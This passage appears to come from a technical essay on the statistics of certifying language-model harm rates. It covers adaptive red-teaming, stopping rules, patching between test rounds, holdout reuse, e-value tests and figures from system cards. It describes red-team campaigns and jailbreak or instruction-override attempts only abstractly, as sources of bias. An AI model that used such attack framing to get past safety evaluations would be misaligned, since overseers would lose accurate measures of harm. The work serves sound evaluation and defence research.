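A slice can be certified only if its definition doesn't depend on the answers used to test it, or if it belongs to a declared collection. Auerbach and colleagues show what can happen otherwise, using a network with 97 links that an algorithm divided into a core of 12 members and a periphery of 72. In the core, 21% of possible links existed, compared with 3% in the periphery. The usual 95% intervals were far apart, at 11.4% to 31.1% and 2.1% to 3.3%. But the network came from a model in which every pair was equally likely to be linked. The algorithm had found a chance concentration of links, and the intervals were calculated as if the core had been chosen in advance.

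A red-teamer can create a safe-looking slice the same way. Suppose the fraud category has 500 prompts and a true harm rate of 1.5%, and the model gives 7 harmful answers. The red-teamer has also recorded 100 yes/no features of the prompts, such as whether they mention a bank. Each feature splits the prompts in half at random, regardless of harm. For any one feature, all seven harmful answers fall in the same half with probability 1/64, so the chance that at least one of the 100 features produces a half with no harmful answers is 79%.

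The half of the fraud requests that doesn't mention a bank contains about 250 harmless answers, which give an uncorrected upper bound of 1.2%. The testers might then announce that this half has a harm rate below 1.2%, when the true rate is 1.5%. If they had declared all 200 halves in advance along with the original 78 slices, a Bonferroni correction would have given a bound of 3.4%.

Bounds can fail even if red-teamers look at the data only once before choosing slices. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) cites Freedman's paradox, in which a researcher screens many useless variables, keeps those that seem to predict the outcome, and finds them significant when testing them on the same data. The paper also notes that adaptive choice does no harm within a class of questions of limited complexity if the sample is large enough to cover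 the whole class. For questions outside such a class, testers need the stronger guarantee defined in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2020), that all intervals hold simultaneously even if each question depends on earlier answers.

### Letting earlier answers decide the next prompt

The exact bound also assumes that each prompt is an independent draw from the slice's distribution and that the number of draws doesn't depend on the results. Red-teamers break the second assumption when they concentrate on slices where they have already found harm.

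Suppose the testers send 20 prompts to each of the same 1,000 slices with a harm rate of 3.5%, abandon those with no harmful answers, and send 80 more to each of the others. They abandon 49% of the slices, all with an observed rate of zero. The rest have an average observed rate of 4.2%. The average over all slices is 2.1%, but a report that the typical slice has a harm rate of about 2% would be wrong. Dividing all harmful answers by all prompts still gives about 3.5%, because the abandoned slices, with fewer prompts, count for less.

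Researchers know this bias from bandit algorithms, which repeatedly choose among several options and favour those that have done well so far. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026) explains that such algorithms make each option's average result too low. An option that does badly at first by chance gets little further data to correct its average. For a red-teamer, a harmful answer counts as a success, so the harm rate is underestimated.

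Larger samples don't necessarily make the bounds reliable. Max-T bounds need averages to be approximately normal in large samples, but *Stable Thompson Sampling* (2025) notes that averages from adaptive data may never approach a normal distribution. *Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data* (2021) found normal-approximation intervals unreliable even at very large sample sizes in simulations with the least favourable differences between two options.

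A red-teamer who writes new prompts in response to earlier answers also breaks the first assumption, which is more serious. Suppose one fraud tactic in ten always gets a harmful answer and the others never do, so a randomly drawn fraud prompt has a harm rate of 10%. The red-teamer picks a tactic at random and, if the first answer is harmless, spends the remaining 99 prompts rewording the same tactic. In 90% of campaigns, all 100 answers are harmless. If the testers treat those answers as independent, they report an upper bound of 2.95%, so their bound is wrong 90% of the time instead of 5%.

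### Stopping when the result looks good

Testers can also go wrong with randomly drawn prompts if they neither fix the sample size in advance nor use a method that allows for repeated checks. For a 1% threshold, the six pass rules in the earlier table range from no harmful answers among 299 prompts to at most five among 1,049. Each rule is valid if testers choose it beforehand. If they check each rule in turn and stop at the first pass, a slice with a harm rate of exactly 1% gets a certificate about 13% of the time.

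If testers keep adding prompts to a slice and rechecking it until it passes, the report might show only the last check, such as 628 prompts with two harmful answers, and claim 95% confidence that the harm rate is below 1%. Testers who never gave up would eventually certify any slice as below 1%, even if its true rate were exactly 1%. Some bounds allow for repeated checks. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives one that remains valid whenever the testers stop.

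Stopping rules can also exaggerate harm. If a red-teamer stops at the first harmful answer and reports one failure divided by the number of prompts tried, a true rate of 1% produces an average reported rate of 4.7%. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) explains that stopping when an average crosses a preset upper limit makes the average too high, whereas sampling more from options that have done well so far makes their averages too low. A red-team campaign may do both, so readers can't tell from the observed rate alone whether it is too high or too low.

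### Patching the model between rounds

Developers often fix the failures that red-teamers find and then run the same test again. The bound assumes that the model doesn't depend on the test prompts, and the fix makes it depend on them. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 4 of 100 fraud prompts, and the developer trains it to refuse those four. The second run produces no harmful answers, so the developer announces that the harm rate for fraud is now below 3%, but the model may still answer 4% of new fraud prompts harmfully.

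A patch can pass by luck even if nobody trains on the test prompts. Suppose a developer tries 20 patches that all leave the true harm rate at 3.5%, and tests each on 100 prompts. If the results are independent, there is a 44% chance that at least one patch shows no harmful responses. Using the same 100 prompts for every patch would correlate the results and change that probability, but choosing the patch with the best score would still favour patches that got lucky.

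Dwork and colleagues cite Kaggle's data-analysis competitions as evidence that repeated testing has this effect. Competitors see their scores on a fixed test set and can submit improved models. At the end, the organisers score the best entries on previously unused data, which frequently reveals that competitors had overfitted their models to the first test set.

*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) treats each proposed change as a hypothesis test and defines the familywise error rate as the chance of approving at least one unacceptable change. Its analysis shows why counting the tests run is not enough to control that rate. If a developer learns only whether each change passed and uses that to choose the next one, there are 1,023 possible tests over ten rounds. The developer runs only ten of them, but which ten depends on the data. If the developer also sees which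 prompts failed, the number of possible tests is far larger.

The first round's certificates lapse as well, even in other categories, because a patch for fraud could make the model more compliant elsewhere.

### Why no certificate can cover every slice

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) explain in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* that a fairness audit can't cover every conceivable group of people, because any classifier that makes mistakes is unfair to the group it misclassified. Testers might want to include every conceivable slice if red-teamers may define slices however they like, but they would face the same problem. One of those slices is the set of prompts that elicit harm from the language model. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, this slice has a harm rate of 100%, however safe the model is overall.

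When a model's answers to the same prompt vary, its harm rate could be below 1% on every prompt, and then every slice would be below 1% too. But testers couldn't establish this from a sample of prompts, because the model might always answer harmfully to a prompt they never drew.

Using only a few broad slices can also hide harmful combinations. Suppose a model answers harmfully to 4% of formal requests in Swahili and 4% of casual requests in English, but never to casual Swahili or formal English. If all four combinations are equally common, both languages and both styles have a harm rate of 2%. A certificate that the harm rate is at most 3% would be true for each language and each style, but false for formal Swahili and casual English. Kearns and colleagues call the same pattern in fairness audits gerrymandering. They address it by restricting the form of the groups, for instance to combinations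 of listed attributes, so that the collection has a finite VC dimension.

The other option is to require a minimum slice size. If a slice makes up at least a share δ of the prompt distribution, its harm rate is at most the overall rate divided by δ. A single bound on the overall rate therefore covers every slice at least that large, including slices someone defines after seeing the data. If all 6,000 sampled answers are harmless, the overall rate is below 0.05% with 95% confidence, so every slice with at least one sixtieth of the prompts has a rate below 3%. Here δ must refer to the slice's share of the distribution, because its share of the sample can be larger by chance.

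This approach stops being useful once harmful answers appear. With 60 harmful answers among the 6,000, the upper bound on the overall rate is 1.2%, and the bound for a slice containing one sixtieth of the total is 74%. No method can do much better without restricting the form of the slices. If the true overall rate is 1% and all the harmful answers come from prompts that always get them, a red-teamer can put all of those prompts in one slice and add harmless ones until it reaches one sixtieth of the total, which gives the slice a harm rate of 60%.

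*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) proves a similar result for prediction ranges. Suppose doctors want ranges that contain the true outcome at least 95% of the time in every group with at least 10% of patients. Ranges that contain it 99.5% of the time overall achieve this, but are very wide. The paper shows that essentially no other method gives shorter ranges unless it makes assumptions about the data or restricts the groups, for example to groups of patients who resemble each other.

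Auerbach and colleagues cover all groups above a minimum share, but networks provide unusually rich data. For two sets of 500 people, one of their intervals extends about 37 standard errors on each side of the estimate, instead of the usual two. It can still be informative because the two sets form 250,000 pairs. In a safety evaluation with one answer per prompt, 6,000 prompts provide only 6,000 answers.

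### Is a red-team campaign a single trial?

Kaur, who works at the research arm of the security company APIsec, proposes counting an adaptive test as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred prompts, each based on the answers so far. A second trial must start again with a different operator or random seed and share nothing with the first. Kaur says that counting each prompt as a separate trial is the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the framework in their own favour.

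The fraud example supports this rule. Each campaign tests one tactic, so 100 harmless answers from the same campaign provide little more evidence than the first. If ten independent campaigns all fail, the exact 95% upper bound on the share of campaigns that succeed is 26%. Showing at the same confidence level that fewer than 1% succeed would take 299 independent campaigns that all fail.

Kaur justifies the rule on the grounds that the prompts are neither independent nor identically distributed, but this does not fully support the rule. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) derives bounds on the average conditional expectation that require neither condition. For a campaign, this is the probability that each prompt would elicit harm, given everything that happened before it, averaged over the prompts sent. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences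 for scalars and matrices* (2025) gives similar bounds for any outcomes between 0 and 1, however that average changes over time.

If a campaign produces no harmful answers, even the simple exact formula still works. However the red-teamer chooses each prompt, the chance of a harmless answer is one minus the conditional probability of harm. A long run of harmless answers is therefore unlikely if those probabilities are high on average. After 100 harmless answers, the 95% upper bound on the average conditional probability of harm is 2.95%, the same as for independent prompts.

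In the fraud example, that bound is correct for the prompts this red-teamer sent. The first prompt had a 10% chance of eliciting harm, and the 99 rewordings of a failed tactic had none, so the average was 0.1%. Randomly drawn fraud prompts still had a 10% harm rate, and another red-teamer would have had a one in ten chance of success. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) makes the same distinction. When means vary, its interval covers the average conditional mean so far, not a fixed value.

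Kaur's rule is therefore right for claims about what the next red-teamer will find, but a hundred dependent prompts can support a precise claim about those prompts. Neither claim extends to the harm rate of a slice, because the red-teamer didn't draw the prompts from the slice's distribution. Bounds for dependent observations do apply to the slice's harm rate if red-teamers choose only which slice to test next and a computer then draws the prompt at random from that slice. Each prompt's probability of eliciting harm, given everything that came before, then equals the slice's harm rate.

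A campaign that finds no failures is also weak evidence of safety unless the red-teamer would have succeeded against an unsafe model. Kaur recommends measuring the red-teamer's success rate on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability, and estimating how often the same procedure succeeds against an acceptable model. In Kaur's illustrative example, one team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, while another breaks 90% and 10%. Five failed campaigns by the first team provide slightly less evidence of safety than one failed campaign by the second.

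## Which guarantees survive adaptive choice?

Red-teamers can name a slice late and still get a valid certificate if the testers have planned for it. The table compares five ways to do this, with a 1% threshold and a 5% error rate, for slices that produce no harmful answers.

| Remedy | What testers may decide late | What they must fix first | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompts for each slice | The slice itself | The rule for drawing its prompts | 348 for the first slice, 944 for the twentieth |
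| A large declared collection | Which declared slice to report | Ten yes/no attributes, which define 59,049 slices | 1,392 in each slice |
| A bound from the overall rate | Any slice with at least 5% of the prompt distribution | The distribution | 6,000 in total |
| A hidden test set that reveals only pass or fail | Up to 20 slices, each chosen after earlier verdicts | The test set, which red-teamers never see | 1,678 in each slice, reusable |
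| A test that may stop at any time | The number of prompts | The size of the bets | 332 for one slice |

### New prompts for each new slice

Suppose a red-teamer has found that the model complies with fraud requests written as recipes. The developer patches the model and wants a certificate for that slice. The testers first write a rule that generates prompts for the slice, such as "draw a fraud request at random from the pool and rewrite it as a recipe with this fixed instruction". They then discard the prompts that led to the discovery and use the rule to draw new ones. If nobody can write such a rule, the slice has no defined harm rate to certify.

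The testers don't know how many slices the red-teamers will propose, so they can't divide the error rate equally. They can instead give the j-th slice the level

α_j = 6α/(π²j²).

The levels add up to α, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. *Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics* (2024) credits this approach, called alpha-spending, to Foster and Stine. With α at 5%, the first slice gets 3.04% and the twentieth 0.0076%. A clean slice then needs 348 prompts if it comes first, 806 if tenth and 944 if twentieth.

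The proof that the familywise error rate stays at or below α is short. Before the testers draw the prompts for slice j, all earlier results and the choice of slice j are settled. Given that history, slice j is an ordinary fixed slice and its prompts are independent draws from it. If the slice is unsafe, the exact test certifies it with probability at most α_j, whatever the history was. If it is safe, no false certificate is possible. Averaging over all histories gives

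P(false certificate for slice j) ≤ α_j,

and adding these up over all j gives at most α.

Tian and Ramdas (2019), in *Online control of the familywise error rate*, give a similar argument for projects in which hypotheses keep arriving, such as a ten-year study of 20,000 mouse strains. The sum doesn't require independent tests, but each test must keep its error rate given the earlier results. Dwork and colleagues point out that this condition fails when analysts reuse data freely, and new prompts restore it. The model may also change between rounds, as long as each certificate is labeled with the version tested and every retest counts as a new slice.

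The number of prompts needed grows with the length of the list. Twenty clean slices need about 15,400 prompts in total, compared with 11,940 if the testers had known there would be exactly 20. Other sequences distribute the prompts differently across slices. *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (2026) mentions levels proportional to j^(−1.6), which would require 381 prompts for the first slice and 858 for the twentieth.

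When a slice is certified, testers can also pass its level on to later slices. In Tian and Ramdas's simplest version, each slice gets its own share plus the whole level of the previous slice if that one passed. After 19 passes in a row, the twentieth slice has a level of 4.85% and needs only 302 clean prompts. If the nineteenth slice fails, the twentieth gets only its own share and needs 944 again. The guarantee survives because, until the first false certificate, only safe slices pass their levels on, so the levels of the unsafe slices never add up to more than α. In simulations, Tian and Ramdas found almost no gain when the real effects were spread evenly through the list, and a clear gain when they were clustered at the start.

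*The Online Closure Principle* (2022) describes a more extreme rule, which tests each slice at the full 5% as long as all earlier slices have passed. A slice can pass with only 299 prompts if none produces a harmful answer, but once one slice fails, no later slice can be certified. Twenty slices with a true harm rate of 0.1% would all pass only 0.25% of the time. With 1,049 prompts per slice and up to five harmful answers allowed in each, they would all pass about 98% of the time. The rule still suits red teaming poorly, because red-teamers look for slices that fail.

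Tian and Ramdas's more powerful methods save error allowance when many hypotheses are false or when p-values are larger than they need to be. Both are common in certification, where most slices are safe and some are far above the threshold. But the proofs require p-values that are independent, or dependent only between tests close together in time. Slices chosen in response to earlier results don't automatically meet this requirement.

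Language-model developers already use new data this way. In *RUBRICWORLD*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) repeatedly edit the scoring instructions of a model that grades essays. They check each edit on answers not used in any earlier round, and accept it only if exact bounds show that it corrects at least 80% of the targeted errors and introduces new errors in at most 8% of the previously correct decisions. Before seeing the results, they choose which score boundaries to check. Their guarantee covers one edit at a time. A joint guarantee would require dividing the error probability across rounds, as they note, and the sequence α_j would do this.

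A developer with a single large sample can split it instead. To flag groups in an infinite collection, Cherian and Candès suggest using one part of the data to discover a few interpretable groups and the other part to test them. Their example of a discovery method is a regression tree, which repeatedly divides the records by their features.

Testers can search one part of the data for slices and test those slices on the other part. This split was proposed for flagging slices with a controlled false discovery rate, but it also works for certificates, because the answers in the second part played no role in defining the slices. Suppose testers explore 3,000 of 6,000 prompts and find ten slices, each with 300 prompts in the other half. With a Bonferroni correction for ten slices and 95% overall confidence, a slice with no harmful answers among its 300 has an upper bound of 1.75% on its harm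 rate. Lowering that bound to 1% would take 528 prompts per slice, again with no harmful answers. A second search for slices would need new data.

### A collection rich enough for later choices

Testers don't need a new sample if the slice someone eventually picks is already in the declared collection. In *Valid post-selection inference*, Berk, Brown and colleagues developed this idea for regression, where researchers often try many combinations of predictors and report the one that looks best. With p predictors, each predictor appears in 2^(p−1) models and can have a different coefficient in each. Berk and colleagues widen the intervals until they cover all p × 2^(p−1) coefficients at once, so the guarantee holds however the researcher chooses a model.

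As p grows, the required interval width grows at a rate between √(log p) and √p, depending on how the predictors are related. The corresponding sample size is proportional to the square of the width, so it grows at a rate between log p and p. Simultaneous coverage carries over to harm rates, but Berk and colleagues' formulas don't, because they assume normally distributed errors with equal variance, which harm labels don't have.

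The testers could label each prompt with ten yes/no attributes, such as whether it is formal, mentions money or asks for step-by-step instructions. A slice requires "yes", requires "no" or ignores each attribute, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 slices. With a Bonferroni correction, a clean slice needs 1,392 prompts at a 1% threshold, less than twice the 732 needed with 78 slices. Each additional attribute triples the number of slices but adds only about 109 prompts.

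The more serious problem is that detailed slices contain few prompts. If every attribute divides 6,000 prompts evenly and independently, a slice that fixes two attributes has 1,500 prompts and one that fixes three has 750. Only the 201 slices that fix at most two attributes are large enough to pass. Tarone's correction ignores slices that could never pass, so it divides the 5% by 201 instead of 59,049. A slice with 1,500 prompts can then pass with up to three harmful answers, whereas the Bonferroni correction would allow none.

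Cherian and Candès's bootstrap can cover an infinite collection of slices if the collection has limited complexity, but its guarantee is for large samples and becomes unreliable when harms are rare. With either method, the labels must not depend on the model's answers. If nobody listed "written as a recipe" among the attributes, labelling the old prompts for it afterwards creates a slice outside the collection.

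### A bound from the overall rate

A third approach, the minimum slice size described earlier, doesn't require a list of slices. Let p be the overall harm rate, and let q be the share of the prompt distribution that belongs to slice G. Then

harm rate of G = P(in G and harmful)/q ≤ p/q,

because harmful answers in G are only some of all harmful answers. With 6,000 clean independent prompts and a 95% bound of 0.05% on p, every slice that holds at least 5% of the distribution has a harm rate below 1%, no matter who names it or when. The minimum share rises quickly once harmful answers appear:

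| Harmful answers among 6,000 | Upper bound on the overall rate | Smallest slice certified at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050% | 5.0% of prompts |
| 1 | 0.079% | 7.9% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 13% |
| 10 | 0.28% | 28% |

For a very safe model, this simple bound is tighter than a Bonferroni correction, even for slices declared in advance. In the 12-by-5 evaluation, each category holds one twelfth of the prompts. If all 6,000 answers are harmless, the overall bound limits the harm rate in every category to 0.6%, whereas the Bonferroni correction for 78 slices gives 1.5%. The limit for each cell is 3.0% instead of 7.1%.

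The improvement works for the same reason as Berger's all-must-pass rule. A completely clean evaluation is unlikely if even one slice is unsafe, so no correction is needed. The advantage disappears at three harmful answers, when the overall bound becomes higher than the corrected bound for a clean slice. Testers who want to report the lower of the two bounds must divide the 5% between the two methods in advance.

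Testers also need to know q, the slice's share of prompts. In a designed evaluation, they can calculate it from the sampling plan. For a slice that somebody names later, they can draw more prompts from the same distribution and count how many belong to the slice, without running the model or a judge. If 80 of 1,000 new prompts belong to it, and the testers allow a 2.5% chance of error for each bound, the share is at least about 6.4% and the overall harm rate is at most 0.061%, so the slice's harm rate is at most just under 1%. If red-teamers name several such slices, the bounds on their shares need their own multiplicity correction.

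The method gives only loose bounds for narrow slices. If Swahili requests about biological weapons make up 0.1% of the distribution, the upper bound on their harm rate is still 50% after 6,000 clean answers. Certifying every slice that makes up at least 1% of the distribution would take 29,956 clean prompts. The method also gives no bound for a new kind of prompt, such as a jailbreak wrapper invented after the evaluation, because its share of the original distribution is zero.

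### Reusing a hidden test set

The reusable holdout allows red-teamers to keep asking questions about the same data. A holdout is a set of records that analysts don't see while they explore. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose an algorithm called Thresholdout that controls access to it. The red-teamer may study a separate exploration set freely. To check a slice, the red-teamer asks what share of all prompts are both in the slice and answered harmfully. The algorithm then takes these steps:

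1. Calculate the share in the exploration set and in the holdout.
2. Compare the difference between them with a threshold T, to which the algorithm has added random noise.
3. If the difference is smaller, return the exploration share unchanged.
4. If it is larger, return the holdout share plus fresh noise, draw new noise for the threshold, and reduce a budget B by one.
5. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

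Exact answers would let a red-teamer learn which accidental patterns the holdout contains and then define a slice to fit them. The noise prevents this by providing differential privacy, a property originally designed to protect individuals in a database. Under this property, replacing any one record changes the probability of any output only slightly. By Bayes' rule, seeing the output therefore changes the odds between possible holdouts only slightly, so the holdout remains almost like a new sample. The property also holds for anything the red-teamer does with the answers, including choosing the next slice.

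Reusing exact holdout results can greatly overstate accuracy. Dwork and colleagues simulated 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records with 10,000 random features unrelated to the outcome. An analyst used both sets to select 500 features and then tested a classifier on the same holdout. The classifier appeared to be more than 63% accurate, although no classifier could do better than 50%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was valid to within the algorithm's tolerance.

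In theory, the number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. The number that do can grow nearly as fast as the square of the holdout size. If each query uses new data, the number of queries can grow only in proportion to the total sample size.

The constants make this guarantee useless for a typical safety evaluation. For m queries with answers accurate to within t, the simpler of the two conditions in Dwork and colleagues' theorem works out to

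n ≥ 1,536 × B × ln(4m/β)/t²,

where β is the probability that any answer is too far off. With 78 queries, a budget of one, β at 5% and t at one percentage point, n is about 134 million. About 40,000 records would be enough for a list of 78 queries fixed in advance. The condition with the better dependence on B only requires fewer records once the budget exceeds about 33,000 overfitted queries.

The tolerance also applies to a slice's harmful responses as a share of all prompts. If the slice contains one sixtieth of the prompts, an error of one percentage point in that share becomes an error of 60 points in the slice's harm rate. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their experiments than the proof requires, and they say the theoretical values are not meant for direct use. Their reported accuracy could still be off by 4 percentage points, which is too much for a 1% threshold.

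Rogers and colleagues found that such worst-case guarantees often require more data than splitting the sample. Their alternative, Guess and Check, lets any method propose an estimate and an interval for each query, then checks the proposal on a holdout. If the proposal passes, the algorithm releases it unchanged. If it fails, the algorithm releases a rounded holdout estimate and makes later checks stricter. The error probability for each check is calculated from two sequences of the form 6/(π²j²), one for the number of queries and one for the number of failures, and a count of the possible earlier answers. If the first 19 proposals pass, the twentieth has an error probability of 0.0046%, compared with 0.0076% for the twentieth slice with new prompts.

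In Rogers and colleagues' experiments, Guess and Check answered roughly 100 times as many queries as the best worst-case bound allowed, and it outperformed simple baselines on datasets of about 2,000 records or more. It did especially well on low-variance queries, which is encouraging for rare harms. But the experiments used interval margins of 5 to 17 percentage points, and the low-variance queries had a true average of 90%, so the results don't show how the method performs at a 1% threshold.

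Testers can do much better by revealing only whether a slice passed. Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018) recommend this in *The Generic Holdout* for scientists who want to confirm a few hypotheses. Suppose a red-teamer proposes 20 slices and learns "pass" or "fail" after each. There is one possible first slice, two possible second slices depending on the first verdict, four possible third slices, and so on, for 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 possible tests. The red-teamer's strategy determines all of these tests before anyone looks at the holdout, so a Bonferroni correction can cover them all. With that correction, a slice needs 1,678 clean prompts to pass at a 1% threshold, and each further round adds only about 69.

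Stopping rules further reduce the number of prompts needed. If the testers stop after the second failure, at most 210 different tests are possible in 20 rounds, so a clean slice needs 831 prompts. If they stop after the first certificate, even 100 proposals allow only 100 possible tests, so 757 prompts are enough. These guarantees are exact and don't require noise, but they hold only if nobody leaks the prompts, the answers or the number of harmful answers to the red-teamer.

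How many prompts the holdout saves over alpha-spending depends on the size of the slices. If each of 20 slices holds a tenth of the prompts, the holdout needs about 16,780 prompts to provide 1,678 in each, slightly more than the 15,400 new prompts that alpha-spending requires. The broader the slices, the fewer prompts the holdout needs. A holdout without any recipe prompts can't be used to certify the recipe slice.

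### Tests that may stop at any time

The methods so far fix the number of prompts for each test, a restriction that e-values remove. An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. An e-process is a running version that keeps this property no matter when the testers stop. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) traces the modern framework to Vovk and Wang and to Grünwald and colleagues.

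One way to construct an e-process is to bet against the claim that the slice is unsafe. Suppose the threshold is 1% and the testers hope that the true harm rate is about 0.1%. They start with a stake of 1. Each harmless answer multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each harmful answer multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. These factors compare how likely the answer is at the two rates. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the expected factor is

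0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1.

If the true rate is higher, the slice is unsafe and the expected factor is below 1. Ville proved in 1939 that such a stake has at most probability α of ever reaching 1/α. With α = 0.05, the testers can therefore certify the slice as soon as the stake reaches 20, and the chance of a false certificate over the whole test is at most 5%.

| Harmful answers so far | Prompts needed with a fixed sample size | Prompts needed when testers may stop at any time |
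|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 332 |
| 1 | 473 | 587 |
| 2 | 628 | 842 |
| 3 | 773 | 1,098 |
| 5 | 1,049 | 1,609 |

In the middle column, the testers must pick one row before they start. In the last column, they can check after every answer and use whichever row they reach first. A slice with a true rate of 0.1% then passes after about 445 prompts on average, and is practically certain to pass eventually if there is no limit on prompts. The same slice passes the fixed test with 473 prompts 92% of the time.

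The bet has to suit the model's true harm rate. If that rate is 0.5%, the slice is safe, but the stake tends towards zero and has only about a 51% chance of ever reaching 20. Testers can divide the initial stake among several bets, each designed for a different harm rate, and add up the results. Repeating the test for every possible threshold gives a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold simultaneously with the stated probability, however long the testers continue. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed this betting construction.

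When there are several slices, each needs a larger final stake. With a Bonferroni correction for 78 slices, the final stake must reach 78/0.05 = 1,560, which takes 813 prompts on a clean slice. Red-teamers may switch between slices and return to earlier ones as often as they like, provided that a computer draws each prompt at random from the chosen slice. If the number of slices is unknown, the final stake for slice j must reach 1/α_j, where α_j is the error probability allotted to that slice.

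In *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) combine both ideas for programs that improve themselves. In each round, the program proposes several edited versions of itself and compares them with the current version on a fixed set of tasks, each scored 0 or 1. The method reads the scores in a random order and stops when its confidence sequences show that one version meets the required improvement or that none does. To cover a series of rounds, they choose per-round error levels that add up to at most α.

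In six recorded series in which a language model rewrote its own instructions, the method needed on average 19.4% of the scores to decide a round and made no wrong decisions. A version that assumed the worst about every unread score needed 39.9%. The guarantee covers the tasks on file. A similar method for harm labels would certify the harm rate on an existing set of prompts, but testers would still need an argument to extend that guarantee to new prompts from the same distribution.

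*CELEUS* (2026) also tests language models on a fixed pool. It uses preliminary scores to pick informative samples and stops when the confidence interval is narrow enough. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) draws on the same line of research, which goes back to Robbins's work on confidence sequences.

### Prompts that depend on earlier answers

Of the five remedies, only sequential bounds remain valid when red-teamers write each prompt in response to the last answer, as they often do. The other four allow adaptive choice of slices, but they require the prompts behind each certificate to be random draws from a distribution.

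With adaptive prompts, the betting test bounds the average conditional probability of harm over the prompts actually sent, (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_n)/n. Here p_t is the probability of harm for prompt t given everything before it. The expected factor for prompt t is 1 + λ(τ − p_t), where λ is about 0.91 in the example. Dividing the stake by the product of these expected factors gives a fair game, to which Ville's result applies. If the average of the p_t is at least τ, the average expected factor is at most 1. The product of positive numbers with an average of at most 1 is at most 1, so the stake can't exceed the fair game's value. There is therefore at most a 5% chance that the stake ever reaches 20 while the average so far is at least 1%. This argument requires the same betting factors for every prompt.

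If a red-teamer sends 1,098 prompts and gets three harmful answers, the testers can conclude with 95% confidence that the average probability of harm over those prompts was below 1%. For a claim about the next red-teamer, they need Kaur's rule, which counts each campaign as one trial. After 29 campaigns without a success, they can conclude, also with 95% confidence, that fewer than 10% of such campaigns succeed. They may check this after every campaign if a single success would end the test without a certificate.

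Testers who also want a slice's harm rate can have a computer send randomly drawn prompts during the campaign, each in a separate conversation. They keep separate stakes for the random prompts and the red-teamer's prompts, and require each stake to reach 40 instead of 20. The resulting bounds, one for the slice and one for the attacks the red-teamer tried, then hold simultaneously with 95% confidence.

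## What do published safety evaluations support?

To turn a published safety score into a certificate, a reader needs the number of harmful answers, the number of independent prompts, a threshold fixed in advance and the number of slices tested. Developers publish these scores in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. From the newest cards, readers can get the numbers of harmful answers and independent prompts for only a few slices, and they have to supply the threshold themselves.

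### How current evaluations divide harms

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, describes a test of harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. That makes 112 combinations of area and language, or 136 slices including the totals for each area, each language and the whole test. Anthropic reports the overall rate and separate rates for a few areas, such as child safety and disordered eating. Its account of the test doesn't give the number of prompts, the number of answers per prompt, or a harm rate that every area must stay below.

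Anthropic tested the model in two configurations. Through the API, with no system prompt, 5.33% of its answers to harmful requests were harmful. On the consumer website claude.ai, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, 0.47% were. The first rate is about 11 times the second, so a certificate for one configuration doesn't cover the other.

As in the 12-by-5 evaluation, one cell could be very unsafe even if the average harm rate is low. With 112 cells of equal size, one cell's harm rate on claude.ai could be 53% if the rates in the others were all zero.

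Anthropic also simulates longer conversations in which a user gradually works towards a harmful goal. It grades them with a different rubric for each risk area and advises against comparing scores between areas. A single threshold for all areas would therefore be stricter in some than in others.

For the main test in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI used difficult conversations, resembling real ones in which its existing models had not yet responded ideally. OpenAI warns that the test's error rates don't represent average traffic. It also scores six categories of risk to users under 18, and gives 95% confidence intervals for jailbreaks about biology, violence and cybersecurity. OpenAI runs the main test without system-level safeguards to ensure that the model itself meets its "safety bar", but its description of the test doesn't define that bar numerically.

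Choosing prompts that defeated earlier models makes a new model look better by comparison. Suppose two models each always answer harmfully to 2% of prompts, and the two sets are unrelated. On a benchmark of the older model's failures, the older model has a harm rate of 100% and the newer one 2%, although they are equally safe. OpenAI acknowledges this effect in its jailbreak tests, where attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. Half of those prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, which tests whether the new model's resistance generalises but doesn't make the comparison with the older models fair.

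A rounded percentage sometimes implies a minimum sample size. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.99% of attempts to override higher-priority instructions. If this is a simple share of attempts and Astra failed at least once, the failure rate is below 0.015%, so there were at least 6,667 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the uncorrected 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be at most 0.071%, which meets a 0.1% threshold. Attempts by an automated attacker that learns from its failures aren't independent, so this bound wouldn't apply to them.

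Academic evaluations can be much larger. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) sent about 41,000 prompts to each of 15 models and scored every answer against 20 safety principles, from child safety to intellectual property. Sampling error is hardly a problem at that size, since a principle with no violations in 41,000 independent answers would have an upper bound of 0.015% on its violation rate, even with a Bonferroni correction for 20 slices.

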